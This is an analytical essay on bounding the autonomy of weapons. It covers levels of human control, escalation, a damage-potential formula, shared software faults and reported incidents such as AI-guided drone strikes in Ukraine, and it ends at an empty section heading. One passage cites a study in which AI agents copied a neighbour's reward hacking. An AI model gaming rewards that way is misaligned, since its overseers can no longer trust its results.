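# Limiting Autonomy in Weapons: Catastrophic Failure, Escalation and Strategic Stability

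## What does it mean to bound a weapon's autonomy?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Such weapons include the automatic guns that have defended warships against incoming missiles for decades, and newer small drones that recognise objects in a camera image and fly into them. Many analysts accept that these weapons have their uses, but argue that armed forces should limit in advance what each one may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They worry about accidents, because a weapon that picks its own targets will sooner or later pick a wrong one, and between two hostile states that mistake could start or widen a war.

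This definition depends on what the weapon does, whatever technology it uses. It follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in 2023. The directive covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" is the military word for attack). Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, a 2024 book chapter, that under this wording a person still has to switch the weapon on. The directive's definition also doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and two ship-defence guns from the 1970s, the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, meet it without any. NATO's definition of autonomy is more demanding. It requires "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness", and it is debatable whether a gun has those. The directive's simpler test seems better for questions of safety,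 because a wrong attack does the same damage however simple the software behind it.

### Three kinds of human control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three arrangements, which differ in what a person can still do while the weapon is working.

A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to approve each attack. The American HARM missile, for example, steers itself towards a radar by following the radar's signal, but a person has picked that radar. A supervised weapon attacks on its own unless someone stops it. The crew of a Phalanx gun sets the speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat, and the gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits while the crew watches and can shut it off. With a fully autonomous weapon, no one can intervene in time.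 The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into. Its operators launch it towards a region where they expect enemy radars, and it flies a search pattern and dives on one. Military writers often describe the three arrangements as a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Only the last two count as autonomous under the American definition.

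HARM and Harpy both hunt radars and could in principle use the same sensor, but HARM's operator chooses a particular radar, while Harpy's operator chooses any radar in a region. Schraagen objects that people make too much of this difference, since both weapons attack only what fits parameters that humans programmed. That is true, and neither weapon sets its own purposes. But HARM's operator can find out before launch what stands next to the target, while Harpy's operator can't do that for every radar in the region.

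A weapon's autonomy has little to do with how sophisticated it is. Scharre treats complexity and human control as independent of each other, and gives the example of a household thermostat, a simple device that runs fully autonomously while the owner is out. A sea mine is among the simplest weapons, yet nobody supervises it once it is in the water. The Maven Smart System is far more advanced than a mine but has far less freedom to act. American forces use it to pick out objects of interest in drone footage by machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following rules someone wrote). According to a 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants Congress to guarantee a human role in lethal decisions, the algorithm identifies possible targets and people decide what to do about them.

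Calling a weapon autonomous is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies which task people have handed over to it, for how long and over what area. A gun that may fire at fast objects closing on one ship, for as long as the crew leaves it on, has narrow autonomy. The same gun with the same software would have much more autonomy if someone left it running unattended beside a civilian airport.

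### Limits in advance

Bounded autonomy is autonomy that someone has restricted beforehand, by target type, area, duration, number of attacks or a requirement for human approval. Schraagen uses the phrase a little differently, to describe all machines. Just as the economist Herbert Simon held that human rationality is always bounded, Schraagen holds that no system is fully autonomous, because people set its parameters. In the debate about dangerous weapons, the practical issue is whether users have set a weapon's bounds deliberately and tightly enough, since every weapon has some.

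A weapon's autonomy can be tightly bounded in one respect and loosely in another. The Phalanx has a narrow target profile and a short range, but it fires without human approval. The Harpy attacks only radars and destroys itself in hitting one, but it can search a wide area. Physical limits can bound autonomy as well as software can. A small fuel tank quite reliably limits how long and how far a weapon can operate, and a malfunctioning gun stops firing when its magazine is empty. All these limits reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

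### Wrong targets and wider wars

The failure that matters most here is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Pentagon's definition also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders. An unintended engagement can happen even when nothing breaks. The Phalanx, working as its engineers designed it, will fire on a friendly aircraft if the aircraft's speed and path fit the target profile.

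Whether such an attack stays a local tragedy depends on how the other side interprets it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Such thresholds are subjective, so one side can cross the other's without noticing. In 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in the war as a major escalation.

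The RAND study sorts escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly widens the fighting. Germany did this in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy, and it brought the United States in on the other side. Inadvertent escalation comes from an act that someone ordered without foreseeing its effect on the rival. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would respond. Beijing had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had missed the warning. China sent in its army, and two more years of war followed. Accidental escalation starts with an act nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night,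 which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the following winter.

An autonomous weapon could play a part in any of these. A commander might release a swarm of them in order to escalate. A weapon that does everything its operators wanted might still cross a line that only the rival can see. A malfunction could also cause a weapon to strike something no one meant to hit. According to RAND's analysis, these cases call for different remedies. Threats can deter a leader who is weighing whether to escalate, but they can't prevent an event that no leader chose. The design of the equipment and the rules under which forces operate it can help prevent accidents.

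The last basic term is strategic stability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, traces it to the nuclear standoff, where the question was whether either side would feel pressure to strike first. In a stable situation neither does, even in a crisis, so war happens only if someone wants it. Suppose two nuclear powers each have submarines that would survive any surprise attack. Each then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and neither gains much by going first. If one of them came to believe that the other could find and sink its submarines, waiting would start to look dangerous, even if no one had attacked.

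### The case for limits

With these terms in hand, the central argument is short.

1. Some failures are beyond anyone's power to prevent. Complex software has more possible states than testers can check, and in war an enemy goes looking for the ones they missed.
2. How bad a failure gets depends on what the weapon is free to do when it happens.
3. In a crisis a rival may read a failure as an attack, because the rival sees the strike and not the fault that caused it.
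4. So armed forces should limit the weapon's freedom of action before they use it.

The first two steps are about engineering, and Scharre supplies most of the reasoning for them. He argues that no one can verify how autonomous weapons will behave under all conditions, and that over a long enough period even unlikely failures happen. He does not claim that these weapons fail often, and allows that they may well outperform people under normal conditions.

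The third step, which concerns politics, is weaker. A rival might just as easily suspect a malfunction, wait for an explanation, or have its own reasons to let the matter drop. On the nuclear question, Horowitz finds plausible arguments in both directions and too little evidence to decide between them. Horowitz also points out that militaries want their systems to work and leaders dislike anything that reduces their control over escalation, so they have good reason to be careful without outside prompting.

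The fourth step needs a premise that the first three do not contain: the drawbacks of the limits must be smaller than the harm from the failures they would contain. Much of the real disagreement is about this premise. ARI, which favours limits, openly acknowledges the difficulty. Autonomy has the greatest military value where an enemy has jammed the radio links, because a drone that needs its pilot is useless there. But no one can call back a drone that has lost its link. A commander could accept the first three steps and still decide that a loosely bounded weapon is worth the risk.

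This argument is about safety, and it is separate from the legal and moral arguments that usually accompany it. The legal argument is about whether an attack without a human decision can comply with the laws of war, and whom a court could hold responsible if it does not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators of such a weapon choose a category of target rather than a particular victim, while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Governments have discussed these matters at the United Nations for years without agreeing on binding rules. The moral argument is that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, because that violates the victim's dignity.

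The three arguments don't always apply to the same weapon. A weapon that never made a mistake would answer the safety argument but not the moral one. Scharre thinks that an autonomous weapon could probably operate lawfully today under the sea, where there are no civilians, if its users sufficiently limited where and for how long it operated. But an unmanned vessel that sank a rival's submarine by mistake during a period of tension could endanger peace more than many unlawful attacks on land. Scharre's paper sets law and morality aside. It assumes that the weapon can do its job lawfully in ordinary conditions, and its safety argument is meant to hold even then.

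### Where things stand in late 2026

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", though the same paper lists the Harpy among the exceptions. That generalisation is now out of date. ARI calls autonomy in lethal systems a half-century-old reality and names the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries alongside Harpy-type munitions. These older air defences follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given shot, and they mostly scan fairly empty skies. Armed forces are now bringing machine learning into weapons for much more cluttered settings, including ground battles and cities, and the Pentagon's leadership has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

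The case that drew most attention in 2026 was a test held around the middle of 2024 near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist* at a press event in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human involved in the final decision. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) adds that human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and that the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The test was reportedly a one-off. Ukraine officially bars its drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack, but officials at the same event said they were discussing with manufacturers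 whether to loosen this rule.

The story rests on one man, who makes drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He said there was no video link, so no operator saw the attack itself. Later flights could show who was dead but reveal little about how each drone had selected its target. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link generally leave little evidence behind. Still, the account is specific, and nothing in it is technically far-fetched. It also illustrates different kinds of bounds. The operators had selected the area, and ten drones that attack by crashing can make at most ten attacks. Within the area, however, Kokhanovskyy said "everything it sees will be killed", so there was almost no limit on target type.

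It may not have been the first such attack. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the experts' report left it unclear whether those drones had killed anyone. A Russian drone near Zaporizhzhia seems to have carried out a later attack of this kind in July 2026, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

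*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that both armies in Ukraine now use AI-powered drones. These drones vary in how much choice they leave to a person, and it is often hard to tell from outside how much that is. One soldier told Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, that the software spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square when the pilot may not even have seen it. If the pilot then confirms the target, the drone is operating as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the link drops and the drone continues by itself to whatever it finds next, the same hardware has become a fully autonomous weapon, perhaps within the same flight. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

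## Why can one fault do so much damage?

A drone that loses its radio link in mid-flight still runs the same software, so it is as likely as before to mistake a tractor for a tank, but now nobody can catch the error. Scharre bases a model of risk on this difference. The model separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, and the main worry about removing the human concerns the consequences.

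In the model, a weapon fails whenever it stops behaving as its operators intended. Operators keep control by predicting how the weapon will behave, so that they use it only where it will behave well, and by stepping in when the prediction turns out wrong. They cannot step in with a fully autonomous weapon, so they rely on prediction alone.

### Damage potential

The damage a failing weapon could do depends first on its inherent hazard, meaning the harm that comes from doing its particular task wrongly in a particular place. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Scharre also lists how long the failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs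 and a small quadcopter with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber would be far more worrying.

Scharre describes these factors in words. For a single weapon they combine roughly as in this simplified formula:

D = h × min(M, r × T)

Here D is the damage potential, h the harm from one wrong attack, M the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for, r the number of attacks it makes per minute, and T the minutes between the first wrong attack and when someone stops it. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. The formula uses it because the attacks end when the ammunition runs out or a person intervenes, whichever comes first. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a failing weapon attacks only wrong targets and that each attack does the same harm. Reach has no symbol of its own, although a weapon that covers more ground will come across more wrong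 targets.

If a faulty drone carries eight missiles and attacks a wrong target every 30 seconds, an operator who stops it after two minutes limits the damage to four wrong attacks. After four minutes the drone has no missiles left, so an operator who takes ten minutes to react prevents none of the attacks. Faster supervision reduces the damage only if people can react before the ammunition runs out. If they can't, the commander can limit the damage only by giving the drone fewer missiles or smaller warheads, or by making it attack much more slowly.

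T is easy to underestimate because it includes the time people need to realise that something is wrong and decide what to do, as well as any delay on the radio link. Scharre compares the supervisor of a fast weapon to someone at the wheel of a self-driving car. An attentive person can use the wheel to prevent an accident when the car is moving slowly, but at motorway speed in dense traffic the wheel gives only an illusion of control.

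People also tend to misjudge the probability of failure, because an error rate that sounds safe can still produce many failures over enough encounters. A Pentagon advisory board found that American Patriot air-defence batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a weapon attacked a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000, two million encounters would mean 200 attacks.

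### Four ways to hunt a radar

Scharre applies the model to four weapons that target enemy radars: the HARM missile, the Harpy, and two reusable drones that were hypothetical in 2016. One drone needs a person's approval for each attack, and the other doesn't. All four weapons could use the same seeker (the sensor and software that find the target), so they could all have the same fault, such as mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

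A HARM missile can hit the wrong object only if that object lies within the seeker's narrow view during a flight of about four and a half minutes. If one hits the wrong object, the crew can stop firing more.

A Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long as a HARM, and it searches a wide area. Both weapons can make only one attack, so the simplified formula gives them the same damage potential if their warheads are equal. Scharre rates the Harpy higher because a faulty seeker with so much time and space is more likely to come across a wrong target. The potential damage also grows with the number of Harpies in the air. Operators who learn of a first mistake can refuse to launch any more, but they may be unable to recall the ones already in flight, so twenty Harpies could make twenty mistakes.

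The drone with human approval can search just as widely. When it finds what seems to be a radar, it sends the data to a person at a remote station, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings. This needs little bandwidth. The person can refuse if the picture shows something else, or a hospital next to the radar. If a missile goes astray after approval, it is only one missile, and the person can withhold the next. This safeguard depends on the person actually checking, and people don't always check a machine they trust.

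The fully autonomous drone carries several missiles and needs no one's approval to fire them. Depending on its design, it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and search over thousands of miles. A fault could lead it to attack one wrong target after another until it had no missiles left.

A reusable drone also raises a problem that doesn't depend on any fault. A Harpy can't come back, so it can't be sent on patrol, and launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol a disputed area before any fighting has begun and return without firing. If it is armed and fully autonomous, its operators have in effect left the decision to start hostilities to its software.

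States might have good reasons to send an armed autonomous drone on patrol. No pilot is at risk, and the drone can react quickly or defend itself when the enemy is jamming its link. Scharre accepts that states may avoid such patrols in peacetime, but finds them plausible in a period of tension, when a single shot can matter most. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it, as its programmers intended, while its government was trying to avoid a war. Human pilots can start wars too, but they can take into account that talks are under way, or that a shot today would be reckless, even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

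### The same fault in every weapon

Armed forces buy weapons in large numbers, and copies of the same software contain the same faults. Scharre therefore asks commanders to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at once could do. The danger is common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. The plant had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods separately, but not against one event that caused all three.

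If 1,000 weapons each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a campaign, and the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is one. Usually none, one or two will fail, and the chance that more than ten will is about one in a hundred million.

Now suppose that the weapons share a single fault, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered during the campaign. The expected number of failures is still one, but in 999 campaigns out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and in the other every weapon fails. If the force instead used ten unrelated programs, each running on 100 weapons, failures would occur in more campaigns but would usually involve only 100 weapons.

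| 1,000 weapons, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing | Expected failures | Chance that any fail | Chance that more than ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Ten programs, each with its own fault | 1 | 1% | 1% (usually 100 weapons) |
| One fault in all of them | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% (all 1,000 weapons) |

Which of these forces is the most dangerous depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If an army can absorb ten wrong attacks but would lose the war after a thousand, the shared fault is by far the most dangerous. Escalation can reverse this. If a single wrong strike were enough to start a war, independent faults would be far more dangerous, since they make at least one failure more likely than not. Shared faults still matter in a crisis, because a rival will probably find it easier to accept one stray missile as an accident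 than a hundred. But the argument about shared faults is stronger for mass attacks on one's own side, or on civilians, than for crises in which any single strike would start a war.

The US Navy seems to have had a failure of this kind in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes press reports that the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and went idle. They relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idle boats at over a dozen. They became a hazard to other vessels, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and going idle is much less dangerous than shooting. Still, a large group of boats failed together, apparently for the same reason.

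A faulty autonomous weapon can cause trouble even if it doesn't fire. Scharre, crediting the disarmament researcher John Borrie, compares one that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Friendly forces would have to keep clear of it, as they would an accidental minefield. Faults might also spread between machines that communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers an analogy from outside weapons. It found that 44% of AI agents with a cheating neighbour in their network also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, although one model in related experiments never copied a cheat.

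### If machines make fewer mistakes than people

People fail in war as well as machines, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in a contribution to Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, calls the present situation of innocent civilians in war "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin argues that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. Its judgment isn't clouded by anger or a desire for revenge, and it can combine information from more sources than a person could in the time available. Arkin admits the technical challenges are profound, such as recognising when an enemy is out of the fight, and doesn't expect quick success. But Arkin argues that if robots came to follow the laws of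 war better than people, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, thinks that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and decades of psychological research have documented how biases and emotions distort their decisions. Because sensors and AI are improving quickly, Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have.

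Suppose autonomous weapons do make fewer errors than people. If 1,000 human-controlled weapons each have a 2 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong attack during a campaign, and their errors are independent, there will be two wrong attacks on average. The chance of more than ten is only about eight in a million. Now suppose they are replaced with 1,000 autonomous weapons that each have half the chance of error but share one fault, so they all fail together. The average falls to one wrong attack per campaign, but over 1,000 campaigns we would expect 999 with no wrong attacks and one in which all 1,000 weapons attack wrongly. Scharre's reply rests on this worst case, which is far worse than anything the human-controlled weapons are likely to produce.

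The reply does not fully answer Arkin's concern for civilians. Across 1,000 such campaigns, the machines would be expected to make 1,000 wrong attacks and the people 2,000, so anyone who simply counts victims should prefer the machines. The worst case deserves extra weight when harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it often does in war. An air force that shoots down one of its own planes can carry on, but one that shot down several hundred in an afternoon might lose the war.

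Arkin and Heller mostly compare machines with soldiers, whereas Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one that may have the same seeker. Both can have much of the machine's precision. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone, but a person still confirms each target. Where this arrangement works, a force can have most of the benefits Arkin describes and still stop after the first mistake. It won't work where the enemy has cut the link between operator and weapon, or where attacks arrive faster than people can judge them.

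One of Heller's own arguments makes the worry about shared faults more pressing. Heller, like Schraagen, holds that these weapons only do what humans have programmed them to do. If so, someone who writes a single bad rule makes a bad decision in advance for every weapon that runs it.

### How shared is a shared fault?

All 1,000 weapons failing is an extreme case, and real forces could stay well short of it. The most direct remedy is to vary the software. Using ten unrelated programs cuts the worst likely case to a tenth, though it also makes some failure about ten times as likely. But different programs may still share faults, because manufacturers may train them on the same images to meet the same military specification.

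*Beyond accuracy* (2020) offers a way to check whether image-recognition programs tend to fail on the same images. Two programs that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so simply counting how often they agree reveals little. The paper uses a measure called κ (kappa), which is zero when two programs agree in their successes and errors only as often as chance would produce, and positive when they agree more often. The measure can also compare programs with people. In an example with 160 line drawings, neural networks that were more accurate on a standard set of photographs were not more consistent with people in their errors. A military buyer could run the same kind of test on competing target-recognition programs before treating them as independent. But averages over ordinary images would not establish that they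 are, because the programs may share a serious fault that appears only in conditions the test left out.

Variety also creates problems. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that backup systems can themselves cause accidents. More parts can interact in more ways, and the people in charge find it harder to see what is going on. With ten programs, crews would also have to learn ten sets of quirks.

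Differences in conditions also limit the damage, because a fault does nothing until something triggers it. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Other F-22s with the same software presumably had the same fault, but they weren't crossing the line. If only one in twenty of the 1,000 weapons encounters the trigger, 50 will fail instead of all of them. The simple arithmetic therefore overstates the chance that a whole fleet will fail by accident. This protection is weaker in war, because an enemy who discovers the trigger will try to produce it everywhere at once.

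Smaller warheads reduce the harm from each wrong attack, but using more of them can cancel the gain. A thousand drones with 40-pound warheads carry the same weight of weapons as Scharre's autonomous bomber, and they can reach many more places. In a crisis, the size of the warhead may hardly matter, because even a small explosion on a rival's warship is an attack on it.

The contrast between machines and people is also less sharp than Scharre makes it. He argues that people are so idiosyncratic that thousands of them would almost never make exactly the same mistake. But armies work hard to make soldiers act alike. UNIDIR notes that organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft-carrier crews, try to prevent errors by reducing human variability. If the shared training is wrong, everyone learns the same mistake. Army investigators found something like this among Patriot crews,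 whom they criticised for "trusting the system without question". A false intelligence report or a bad order can also mislead every unit that receives it.

So human failures are correlated too, and even a small correlation has a large effect. If the failures of any two units among 1,000 have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the number of failures (a measure of its spread around the average) is about eleven times what it would be if the units failed independently. If all the units share a fault completely, the variance is 1,000 times the independent value. Human armies probably lie somewhere between these two cases, but nobody seems to have measured where.

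Unlike simple machines, people can notice that an instruction makes no sense, which gives them some protection against shared errors. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E aircraft were sent to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. Scharre recounts how one crew launched a remotely steered weapon at coordinates from its operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple, and the weapons officer steered into an empty field. Every bomb that simply followed those coordinates would have hit the church.

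## In what ways do autonomous weapons fail?

How far a failure spreads depends largely on its cause. A software bug can bring down every drone that runs the same code, whereas a cracked rotor brings down only one. Scharre lists malfunctions, software bugs, changed surroundings, hacking and human error among the possible causes. Most of the publicly known failures since 2025 happened in tests where no weapon attacked anything, so they are better evidence of how these weapons fail than of how much damage the failures would cause.

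### Broken parts and bad code

Hardware usually fails one machine at a time. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter made by Anduril, fell to the ground during US Army training in Germany. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem, but an Army major said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold. Cold affects every aircraft exposed to it, whereas a rotor fault may affect only one. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky also describes two failed tests of the company's Altius drone. One drone fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres over an air base in Florida, and the other went into a spiral and crashed. Anduril dismissed such reports as selective negative press from competitors, according to The Daily Upside, though developers do expect some prototypes to crash.

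A software fault can disable a whole group of autonomous weapons at once, as one apparently did to the Navy's drone boats in May 2025. According to a press report quoted in Law in Action, four sailors then took the unusual step of warning in the routine follow-up report that the force was in extreme danger and people could die unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration.

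Faults are also common where one company's software meets another's. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents with drone boats. In June, a BlackSea Technologies boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, apparently because someone had mistakenly sent a command that started its engine. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention. In July, during a test off California, a boat from BlackSea's rival Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the moving boat riding up over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

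The video shows the boats colliding, but the cause is much less certain. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two other people, but it has not said whether the accidents were the reason.

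The Navy kept using both companies' boats. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a Saronic boat had rescued the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea. In July, Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the BlackSea model had taken part in its first live-fire exercise. Two successes can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the 2025 accidents were early problems rather than lasting flaws in the technology.

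### Conditions nobody planned for

Some software works correctly until a situation arises that its programmers never considered. In February 2007, F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan had computer failures at the international date line. The pilots lost navigation and fuel data and some communications, but they could still see their refuelling tankers and followed them back to Hawaii. Engineers corrected the code within days.

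The designers could have anticipated the problem, because the date line is well known. Longitude jumps there from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. An aircraft that flies from 179.9 degrees west to 179.9 degrees east has moved only 0.2 degrees, but a program that subtracts one number from the other gets 359.8. Whether or not this was the exact error in the F-22, it shows how code can pass every test on one side of the date line and still fail once the aircraft crosses it.

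The F-22s all failed because they all crossed the line. This kind of failure affects every weapon that meets the same condition, whether that is a single drone in an unusual part of a valley or a whole force on its first day in a new theatre. The pilots could improvise, but an unmanned aircraft would have needed another program, written in advance, to do what they did.

### When a learned system meets something new

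A machine-learning system may rely on incidental features of its training images, such as the camera angle or the colour of the ground. When those features change, the system can fail even though the target looks much the same to a person.

Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a case in 2021. An experimental program had learned to find a missile in images taken at an oblique angle. When its developers gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence estimate was about 90 percent. Weather can have a similar effect. American officers said in 2024 that their soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, and the Maven system about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

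A high average score does not rule out this kind of failure. Suppose a program classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent. If the 200 errors are scattered at random, the program will probably do about as well in winter as in summer. But if the errors are the test's only 200 pictures of snow, the program has the same accuracy, and a weapon that relied on it would probably misclassify every image in a snowy campaign.

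The average can mislead even if the program performs exactly as it did in the test. Say it recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. The share of its attacks that hit the wrong thing then depends on how many tanks there are:

| | Test range | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Tanks attacked, on average | 950 | 9.5 |
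| Other vehicles attacked, on average | 10 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 1% | 91% |

The accuracy is higher in the countryside because the program correctly ignores 9,900 vehicles that aren't tanks. But more than nine in ten of its attacks are wrong. A buyer would need to know the error rate for each kind of object in each kind of condition, and how common those objects and conditions will be where the weapon operates. Armies can measure some of this in advance, but not for conditions they haven't thought of.

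When conditions change for all the weapons that use the same trained model, they can all start misidentifying targets at once. Misidentification is also harder to notice than a software crash. The F-22 pilots knew immediately that something was wrong, but a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks flies normally and reports success.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where onboard AI picked the exact object to hit, "most likely propane tanks" (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,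 a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, commercial minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, in wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Reporters from *The New York Times* photographed two of them, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. But the reporters saw the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article.

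These facts make it very unlikely that a pilot was steering. They don't show that the drone selected its own target, because a drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates. The minicomputer doesn't show this either. The drones also used theirs to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. The best evidence for autonomous targeting is the code. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they could read which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but so far the claim comes only from one side in the war.

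It is less clear that the AI misidentified anything. The drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. This was a navigation failure, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, people chose a civilian target, and the software was guiding the drone towards it. The drone's autonomy was rather narrow, covering one station and one attack, but these limits did not protect anyone at the station because the people who set them had included it as a target.

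Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the drone used in the attack as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated training is cheap and can cover many situations, but a real street contains clutter that the simulation may lack. Any link between that clutter and the wall is a guess.

### Right by the rules, wrong in context

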